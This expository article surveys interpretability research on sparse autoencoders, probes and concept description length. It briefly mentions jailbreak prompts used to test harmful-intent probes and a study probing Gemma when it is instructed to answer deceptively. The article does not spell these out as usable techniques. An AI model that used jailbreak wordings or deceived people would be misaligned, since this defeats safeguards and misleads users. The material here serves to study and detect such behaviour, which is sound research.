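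They explain the result with a game of inventing vocabulary. Suppose you see a tree beside a sidewalk from your window every day. With a very small vocabulary, you might invent the word "sidewalktree" for both, but then you have no word for a tree on its own. You could add the word "nosidewalk" and call a lone tree a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", but you would then have as many words as if you had used "tree" and "sidewalk", and you would need two of them to describe a lone tree instead of one. The ordinary words are better once you need to describe the two things separately.

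If a system has to describe many situations in few words, and things combine freely in those situations, then some choices of primitives are better than others. This is a possible answer to Goodman's problem with "grue". Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem implies that any preference among primitives must come from outside logic. Here it comes from the situations and the limit on length, rather than from anyone's taste.

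### Why real dictionaries might still differ

Nobody trains a dictionary large enough to hold every feature of a language model, so Peng and colleagues also prove a result about dictionaries that are too small. They call it the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of texts in which atomic feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all features except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ that comes close enough to the lowest possible error will contain a close match for feature $i$ if

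$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of either dictionary. The dictionary must use the right number of active features. The training texts must also let features vary in strength and must not contain pairs of features where one always comes with the other, although a separate theorem covers general features that are active whenever a more specific one is.

As a dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the condition holds for rarer features. Dictionaries of different sizes should therefore share the most common features and differ in the rest. This would explain why the features that recur between runs tend to be common.

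It could also explain why overlap falls as dictionaries grow. If the $n$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/n^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ greater than one, the theorem guarantees a number of features proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, this number grows as the square root of $m$, so making a dictionary four times as large doubles the number of guaranteed features but halves their share of the total. The guarantee gets weaker as $\alpha$ approaches one, its value under the version of Zipf's law in the last section. In simulations, autoencoders recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, but a small guaranteed core still allows much disagreement between runs.

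Peng and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to the number of features available for a family of concepts. Suppose a model has atomic features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has room for only one feature, it learns a blend that is active for every pet. If it has room for two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general feature disappears. If it has room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, and the general feature returns.

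### Testing the theory

The theory therefore predicts that many features of small dictionaries persist in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different texts share features, and that general features reappear in large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on the vectors that a Google model and an Nvidia model produced for 90 million texts.

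In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73 percent of the directions for the Google model and 69 percent for the Nvidia model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing the texts on which features were active, instead of their directions, gave 60 and 66 percent. More common features were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

When sparse dictionaries of 16,384 features were trained on different text collections, such as one built from Wikipedia and one with no Wikipedia material, between 26 and 59 percent of their directions matched, depending on the pair. With principal component analysis on the same collections, at most 15 percent of directions matched, and typically about 1 percent. Similarities between the collections therefore don't fully explain the agreement between sparse dictionaries.

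To test the third prediction, the researchers used categories with several levels, such as places and biological species, and measured how well the best single feature picked out each category. On average, the two largest sizes did best at every level. The feature for the prefix "a" is a clear example of a general feature that disappears and returns. The table shows how often the best feature for this prefix was active on inputs with four longer prefixes.

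| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary of 2,048 features had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each included part of the direction for "a". In the largest dictionary, these features were nearly independent of the general feature.

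However, Peng and colleagues allowed the larger dictionaries more active features, up to 128 compared with 32 for the small ones. When they raised the limit for the small ones to 128, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from too tight a limit on active features. Leask and colleagues, whose largest dictionary had 98,304 features, expected larger dictionaries to contain more combinations. Both views can be right if larger dictionaries contain more combinations under a tight limit but more atomic features under a looser one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the limit was too tight in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which case some of the more specific features in those dictionaries would be combinations.

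These results support the theory, but they are also consistent with a weaker conclusion. The 4,096-feature dictionaries had roughly 2,900 persistent features, which would make up only about 2 percent of a 131,072-feature dictionary. The test provides little evidence about the stability of the other 98 percent, where the rare concepts are.

Two directions that count as a match can also differ substantially, since a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions would almost never be that close, so the matches are not due to chance. But if a learned direction is an equal blend of two perpendicular atomic directions, its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, so the "sidewalktree" direction would count as a match for "tree". The test therefore can't rule out that some of the persistent features are blends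 rather than atomic directions.

Both models were also embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search or comparison. Paulo and Belrose, like most of the researchers who found instability, used vectors from inside language models that write text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on those vectors next. The theory may fit embedding vectors better, because designers train embedding models to make similarity of meaning easy to read from the vectors.

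### When a dictionary is unique

If there is a unique dictionary, an autoencoder should be able to find it repeatedly. Statisticians call something identifiable if enough data would determine what it is. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this idea to autoencoders and points out that two runs have to agree on which features are active for a given text as well as on the directions.

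Two autoencoders with the same dictionary can describe the same text with different features. Suppose the dictionary contains perpendicular directions $a$ and $c$ of length one, and also the direction halfway between them, $b = (a+c)/\sqrt{2}$. One autoencoder could represent the vector $a + c$ with two features, as one of $a$ and one of $c$, while the other could represent it with one feature, as $\sqrt{2}$ of $b$. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that some dictionaries always allow a second encoder that is equally accurate but activates different features.

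They also prove that two runs will nearly agree on both directions and activations if the rebuilt vectors are accurate, if features that compete to describe the same texts have sufficiently distinct directions, and if features occur in varied combinations and strengths, so that no two always appear together. These conditions are close to those in Peng and colleagues' theorem, but they apply to the texts a model actually receives, not to every possible combination of features.

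Nelson and colleagues then changed the standard TopK autoencoder to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative activations so that opposites could share a direction. They also penalized overlapping directions and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. They tested the changes on artificial data made from 4,096 known random directions and on vectors from Pythia 160M. In the table, similarity is averaged over matched directions in two runs, and overlap is the number of features that both runs activate on an input divided by the number that at least one activates.

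| Autoencoder | Artificial data: similarity | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With all three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Each run activated 40 features per input, so an overlap of 0.40 means two standard runs on Pythia typically shared about 23 of those 40.

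With all three changes, the autoencoder found almost exactly the same dictionary every time on data known to have one. On Pythia, the same design was slightly less consistent than the standard one, even though it rebuilt the vectors more accurately. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training process, which may settle on different solutions from different starting points. Pythia's vectors may instead have no exact sparse dictionary. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found in other models is consistent with this, but neither that error nor the Pythia result rules out Nelson and colleagues' more hopeful explanation.

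Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, explain why data alone can't settle whether there is one natural set of basic features. They treat concepts as hidden causes that generate a model's vectors. Suppose there are only two possible vectors, $u$ and $v$, each occurring half the time. One explanation has two equally common concepts, one that always produces $u$ and one that always produces $v$. Another has a concept that is present three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, along with a rarer concept that always produces $v$. Both explanations predict the same data, but if you see $v$, you can identify which concept is present under the first explanation, while under the second the two concepts are equally likely.

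Choosing between such explanations requires assumptions about how concepts behave, for instance that they are sparse or that they produce vectors without noise. The right assumptions can lead to a unique answer, but it is only as reliable as they are. A concept's description length can therefore be a fact about the model, provided the model builds each vector from only a few features.

### Whether different models share features

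If a set of features were natural in a stronger sense, different models would learn it independently. Peng and colleagues compared the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models by looking for features that were active on the same texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features (8 percent) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 percent) matched at 0.5. The shared features include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetches, a genus of flowering plants, so the overlap isn't limited to very general concepts.

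In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that such agreement will grow as models become more capable. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some models learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, captions and photographs are shadows of the same things, so models that learn enough from either will form similar representations.

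The main evidence concerns which inputs a model places close together. Suppose the captions a language model places nearest to "a red tractor in a field" describe the same photographs that an image model places nearest to the photograph of that tractor. The two models then place the same things close together. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap tended to be higher for more capable language models, though it was still far from complete.

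Peng and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis would follow if all models built their vectors from the same atomic features. Each model would have its own directions for these features, but a given input would produce the same list of activations, and larger models would include more of the list. They also cite evidence that the outputs of larger models are becoming more alike than their rising accuracy can explain.

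Models from different companies could learn similar features even if those features aren't natural, because they train on much of the same web text with similar architectures and objectives. Similarities between models that have less in common, such as text and image models, would be more convincing evidence. But people write the captions and choose what to photograph, so both kinds of data already reflect human categories.

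Measures of similarity can also be misleading. One widely used measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two models' tables of dot products between all pairs of inputs. If two models gave unrelated random vectors of $d$ dimensions to $n$ inputs, the measure would still be about $d/(d+n)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.43 for vectors of 768 dimensions and 0.80 for vectors of 4,096, so wider models would look more alike even if they had nothing in common. Subtracting the score for shuffled inputs removes this effect. Counting shared neighbours is much safer, because two unrelated models would agree on only about 1 percent of each input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

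Two models could score as perfectly similar and still have different basic features. Rotating all of a model's vectors together changes none of the distances or dot products between them, so these measures don't distinguish one set of axes from another. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar within a single model, where different runs covered the same region with different features. Convergence in the sense of Huh and colleagues is therefore compatible with having no preferred dictionary. The matches between individual features are better evidence for a shared set of basic features, but they cover at most a fifth of the dictionary.

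### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth bases his argument for convergence on the structure of the world instead of the behaviour of models. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect on things far away, and that what does matter at a distance fits into a short summary. The exact positions of the molecules in a tank of gas barely affect anything outside it, but the temperature and pressure do. A wide range of minds should therefore develop concepts like temperature, because they need such concepts for prediction.

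In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth put this in terms of probability. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two parts of the world, such as the first and second thousand flips of a biased coin. A summary is natural if, once you know it, learning $X_1$ doesn't help you predict $X_2$, and if you can work out the summary from either part alone. The coin's bias meets the first condition, because the two sets of flips are independent once you know the bias. It nearly meets the second, because a thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points.

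Suppose one learner uses a summary $A$ that makes the two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, independent once $A$ is known, and another uses a summary $B$ that can be worked out from either part alone. A quantity fixed by each of two independent variables cannot vary, so $B$ cannot vary once $A$ is known, and $A$ therefore determines $B$. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the two learners have the same concept apart from its name.

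The argument is stronger than an appeal to similar training because it doesn't depend on how either learner works. It does require the learners to agree about the probabilities and how to divide the world into parts, and the choice of parts plays much the same role as a choice of primitives. Real concepts also meet the conditions only approximately. Even with the same information, two learners may need descriptions of different lengths for the same concept. For example, a learner that stored green and grue separately from the date would have all the information needed for both, but the argument doesn't determine which of them should have its own direction.

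One could instead expect stronger models to drift away from human categories. People's concepts reflect what they can see, how much they can remember and what they need to talk about. A system without those limits might predict better with categories that no human language has a word for. Models trained on human text would first learn human concepts, because those help predict what people write, and would then learn other concepts as they improved. Researchers have already searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that human experts lack.

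If the recovery principle is right, these two expectations conflict less than they seem to. A system with room for more features would keep the common ones and add rarer ones, so it could share most everyday concepts with people and also have many that people lack. But the principle is about enlarging the dictionary for a fixed model. A more capable model could also reorganise the features it already has.

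Many of the features that researchers have found so far make sense to people, which Peng and colleagues call "quite amazing". They suggest that humans and models may share concepts because both rely on sparse descriptions. But researchers usually judge a feature by whether someone can write a short explanation that predicts when it is active. If a model had a useful concept with no short English description, its feature would score low and look much like a failure of the autoencoder.

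## Measuring with probes how hard a concept is to read out

If you already know which concept you want to test, a probe requires only texts that people have labelled as examples or non-examples of it. Because you don't need a dictionary of features or an explanation of any feature, you can test for a concept that has no feature in any dictionary. Researchers can also measure how much data and computation the test takes.

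### Training a linear probe

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 concepts, including whether a news headline had appeared on the front page. They started with headlines labeled 1 if they had and 0 if they hadn't. They ran each headline through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and saved the model's vector for the last token at layer 20. By the last token, the model has processed the whole headline.

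The next step was logistic regression, which finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$P(\text{front page}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the vectors $h$ of front-page headlines and close to 0 for the others. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Finally, they tested the probe on headlines that they had kept out of its training.

Only the last step gives information about the concept. Gemma 2 9B's vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any labels on up to 3,585 texts, unless the vectors happen to line up in an unusual way. A perfect score on the training texts may therefore be no evidence that the vectors encode the concept.

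Kantamneni and colleagues scored their probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random example of the concept a higher probability than a random non-example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. AUC is a fairer measure than accuracy for rare concepts. If a concept applies to 1 percent of texts, a probe that labels every text negative is 99 percent accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

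The choice of non-examples also affects what a probe detects. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians, which may be detecting political content in general if all the texts are names of people, or people in general if the non-examples are random words.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

A probe can also do well on new texts without revealing much about the model, because the probe may have learned most of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this with parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, an early language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence, and trained probes to predict which of 45 tags, such as "plural noun", applied to each word.

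Hewitt and Liang then designed a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

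| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors mark parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy only because word identity is easier to extract from it.

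Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task only memorises each word's tag, whereas in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped sharply when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the two.

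Later researchers have designed controls for the specific shortcut that might inflate a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success or failure from vectors at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success was more common at some positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

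### Readout difficulty in bits

Control tasks help show whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model's vectors, but they don't measure how much effort the readout takes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors for $n$ texts, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are $K$ possible labels and she ignores the vectors, she needs $n\log_2 K$ bits.

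A good probe can shorten the message. If the probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, Alice can send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9, and about 6.6 bits when $p$ is 0.01. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and sending it would take bits too.

The online code gets around this. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe, and both of them train the same probe on that block. She uses its probabilities to send the next block, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the blocks end at labels $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S = n$, the total is

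$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $x$ stands for the vectors in a block and $y$ for their labels, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probability the probe gives after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Voita and Titov call $L$ the codelength. It is short when a probe predicts labels well after training on few examples.

Without a probe, 10,000 yes-or-no labels take 10,000 bits to encode, so a codelength of 2,000 bits is a fivefold compression. Suppose probes for one concept are no better than guessing until they have been trained on 625 labels, and then give every correct label a probability of 0.9. The first 625 labels take 625 bits and the other 9,375 take about 1,425, for a total of about 2,050. If probes for a second concept need 5,000 labels to reach the same level, the total is about 5,760 bits. The second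 concept therefore takes almost three times as many bits to read out, even though the final probes are equally good.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with about 950,000 tags, which would take about 5 million bits to encode without a probe. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before the model takes the sentence into account.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
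|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 | 515,000 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 | 717,000 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode because the probe had to memorise them word by word. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten had a shorter codelength for the real ones.

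A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar codelengths. It also removed unneeded units from the probe. At layer 1 of the model, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. So a concept that takes few examples to read out also seems to need only a small probe.

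A short codelength can be misleading for rare concepts. If a concept applies to 1 percent of texts, Alice can send 10,000 labels in about 808 bits without using the vectors, by assigning "no" a 99 percent probability each time. This is a twelvefold compression compared with sending one bit per label, even though nothing is read out of the vectors. A probe's codelength for a rare concept should therefore be compared with this lower baseline, which Voita and Titov mention as another trivial code.

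### Information a simple probe can use

Codelength also depends on how many labels there are. A related measure is how much the best possible probe of a given kind could tell you about the concept, ignoring how hard that probe is to find. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces this measure with the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they contain almost no usable information for someone with ordinary computers and no key.

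Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that probe $f$ gives to label $y$ when its input is $x$. The uncertainty that remains after using the input is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

which is the average number of bits per label with the best probe in the family. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for probes that ignore the input. The usable information is the second quantity minus the first, which is the average number of bits per label that the input saves.

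If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible probe, usable information equals Shannon's measure. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. For example, suppose the concept is the exclusive-or of two random yes-or-no inputs, $a$ and $b$. A linear probe on $a$ and $b$ can do no better than guess, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer of a network also computes "$a$ and $b$", the exclusive-or equals $a + b - 2(a \text{ and } b)$. A linear probe can then get arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information is 1 bit. Shannon's measure is 1 bit in both cases. Computation can never add to Shannon information, but it can make information usable, which is much of what a network's layers do.

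This separates the strong claim from the weak one more cleanly. The strong claim holds for a layer whose vectors contain no Shannon information about the concept. The weak claim, that the concept is merely hard to read out, holds if the vectors contain plenty of this information but a linear probe can use little of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this can happen when a representation encodes something in a highly nonlinear form. In practice, Shannon information is very hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions, so the weak claim is much easier to test.

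*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for single cases. If using a text's vector raises the probe's probability for the correct label from 0.5 to 0.9, that text supplies 0.85 bits. If the probability falls to 0.25, the text supplies −1 bit, and the probe would have done better without the vector. A concept that is easy to read out on average could therefore be hard to read out in particular examples.

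### Counting the units a concept needs

An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the vector, while a sparse probe can use at most $k$ of them. The smallest $k$ that works is therefore an estimate of how many units it takes to read out the concept. When the units are the features of a sparse autoencoder, this estimate is close to the concept's description length.

Finding the best $k$ units is difficult because there are so many combinations, about $8 \times 10^{17}$ for five units out of 10,000. Researchers therefore usually shortlist the units whose average activity differs most between examples and non-examples. Gurnee and colleagues used this approach to look for more than 100 properties in the neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some properties of the wider context, such as whether the text is Python code, each seemed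 to have a dedicated neuron. In the early layers, detecting compound words like "social security" required combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, although many properties showed no such trend.

A sparse probe's errors can show how a unit differs from the concept. If a neuron is active only on French text but misses much of it, it may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. If it is active on all the French text and much other text, it may respond to something broader or to several unrelated things.

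### Sparse features compared with raw activity

If sparse features match a model's own concepts, probes that use them should need fewer examples and be less likely to rely on incidental patterns in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 datasets. They used autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, and gave each probe the 16 or 128 features that best separated the training examples. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on the model's raw vectors.

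The researchers mainly wanted to know whether adding sparse-feature probes to the other methods helps. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, a sparse-feature probe was picked on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. When there are more methods to choose from, it is more likely that the one picked did best on the validation data by luck.

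Sparse features brought no meaningful average improvement even when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made positive examples as rare as 5 percent, or flipped up to half of the labels at random. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call these results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

Such disagreements arise partly because sparse-feature probes are compared with stronger or weaker ordinary probes. When sparse-feature probes could combine information from every token in a text and ordinary probes could use only the last one, the sparse-feature probes did better on 19.6 percent of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

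Several of the datasets tested whether a text contained a particular phrase, including technical terms such as "second derivative", "gene expression" and "prime factors". But the averages don't separate these from everyday phrases, and detecting a phrase is easier than detecting an idea that the text never names. The test with few positive examples isn't quite a test of rare concepts either, because a concept can be rare in a probe's training set but common in the language model's training text.

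A feature can be far from the concept it seems to match. For example, a single feature detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made a similar comparison for an abstract concept, whether a user's request has harmful intent. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some of the test prompts used unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as prompts that only asked the model to repeat a text in capitals.

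A linear probe on the raw vectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the new prompts. No single sparse feature fit even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 features fit the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

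### Easy to read out, but with no feature of its own

Harmful intent is therefore very easy to read out from Gemma's vectors, yet it matches no single feature. This can happen when a linear probe adds up many weak clues. Suppose the activations of 400 independent features follow bell curves, and a concept shifts each of them by 0.2 standard deviations. Any one feature would have an AUC of about 0.56, twenty together about 0.74, and all 400 together 0.998. Such a concept has a long description in that dictionary of features, but a probe can extract it with a single dot product.

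Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for their result. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, so that the probe assembles one from many other concepts. Or the model may have one that the autoencoder learned badly or missed. Some evidence supports the second kind of explanation. On the new prompts, a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt vectors scored about 0.05 lower in AUC than one trained on the original vectors, so the autoencoder had lost something relevant. The improvement from further training on chat data also suggests that the original dictionary was a poor fit. The researchers guess that a mixture of causes is responsible.

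A concept without its own feature may still be easy for the model to represent. A probe may also read out a concept easily even if it isn't one of the model's primitives. People supply the labels, and the probe may find a direction that fits them even if the model never treats the labeled texts as a group.

### Known and unknown concepts

These comparisons all measure how well sparse features detect a concept chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse features are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. The group, which includes the three researchers who proposed the theory of atomic features, accepts that sparse features often do worse at detection and suggests that this is because the rebuilt vector contains less information than the original. But you can't use a probe to discover which concepts predict whether people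 will click on a headline, because you have to choose the concept before you can train the probe.

While looking through the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the DeepMind team noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so any probe could have used punctuation as a shortcut. The team fixed the data before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too.

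Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes can reveal some of the same dataset problems as sparse features. One sparse feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops, and ChatGPT's texts in that dataset were more likely to end with one. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation. This method needs an existing label to predict, whereas a dictionary can suggest concepts without one. But dictionaries mostly cover common concepts, so they are less promising for discovering rare ones.

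### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is in the vector. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the output changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features used by a probe that detects whether a statement is true with the features the model uses to answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, with an instruction to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. The first ranking used the dot product of the probe's direction with each feature's direction, which measures how heavily the probe weights the feature. The second used how much a small change in the feature's activation changed the model's preference for "True" over "False". About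 12 percent of the top features appeared in both rankings. This is far more than chance would produce, but it means the probe and the model rely on largely different features.

Next they removed groups of features from the model's vectors. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 percent for 16 random features. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did.

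The size of the gap is less certain than which group of features has the larger effect. The researchers selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which would favor a larger effect. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were closer, at 12 percent for the shared features and 8.5 percent for those specific to the probe. The study also covers only one probe on one model. Earlier work showed that moving the model's vectors along this probe's direction affects its answers. The model therefore seems to use the direction as a whole, even though many of the features that the probe weights most heavily have little effect on the answers.

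## Putting rare technical ideas into everyday words

A probe can read a concept directly from a model's vectors, but people and language models mostly have to express concepts in words. Rare technical ideas are a good test of how many words this takes, because everyday vocabulary has no short names for them.

### How long the name of a rare idea should be

Coding theory, the mathematics of representing messages briefly, gives a standard for the length of a name. Suppose meaning $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$ and its code is $\ell_i$ bits long. The average message then has a length of

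$$\bar\ell = \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i$$

The listener also has to know where each code ends. One way to ensure this is to never let one code be the beginning of another, and this is possible only if the lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality:

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1$$

The inequality limits how many short codes there can be. An 8-bit code uses 1/256 of the total, while a 20-bit code uses about a millionth. The average length is lowest when each meaning's share of the total equals its probability, which makes its code length $\ell_i = \log_2(1/p_i)$. An idea that comes up once in a million words should therefore get a code of about 20 bits, and one that comes up once in a thousand words should get about 10.

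In a vocabulary of 1,000 words, each word carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. An idea that can be encoded in 20 bits should therefore take about two words. A 40-word paraphrase can take up to 400 bits, though the actual number is lower because listeners can guess many words from the ones before. Even at 5 bits a word, the paraphrase would take 200 bits, ten times as many as needed.

Paraphrasing a rare technical idea adds little to what most speakers say. If the idea comes up once in a million words, using 40 words for it instead of two makes their speech 0.004 percent longer. But in a textbook where the same idea comes up once in 200 words, the paraphrase would make the book 19 percent longer. Specialists therefore need short names for ideas that other people can paraphrase.

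There is good evidence that languages balance brevity against precision in roughly this way, at least for common meanings. English uses "you" for one person or several, while Turkish has "sen" for one and "siz" for several. Turkish speakers have an extra form to learn, but it leaves their listeners less to guess. Osmelak, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication*, measured this trade-off for pronouns and verb endings. They trained a small neural network to spell out the form for each meaning, giving more weight to meanings that people need more often. They counted a system as simple if the network learned it quickly, and as accurate if a listener could recover the meaning from the form.

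Researchers compared real systems with altered versions made by swapping which forms expressed which meanings. For pronouns from 561 languages, 72 percent of the altered versions were worse than the real one on at least one measure and no better on the other. Only 2 percent were at least as good on both. For verbs, the figures were 76 and 4 percent. These results don't show that the real systems are the best possible, since the alternatives were only rearrangements of existing forms.

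Osmelak and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found near-optimal trade-offs in words for colours, relatives and numbers. These are all small sets of meanings that nearly every speaker needs. It is less clear how well the result applies to technical terms, which only a few speakers need.

### What an everyday version of "eigenvector" leaves out

"Eigenvector" is a term from linear algebra. In everyday words, an eigenvector is "an arrow that the change stretches but does not turn". That is ten words, or at most 100 bits if all of them are in the thousand-word vocabulary. The mathematical definition is that a nonzero vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $A$ if

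$$Av = \lambda v$$

for some number $\lambda$, called the eigenvalue. For example, take the matrix that changes the arrow $(x, y)$ into $(2x+y,\; x+2y)$. It changes $(1,1)$ into $(3,3)$, which points the same way and is three times as long, so $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It leaves $(1,-1)$ as it was, so that arrow is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. But it changes $(1,0)$ into $(2,1)$, which points in a new direction.

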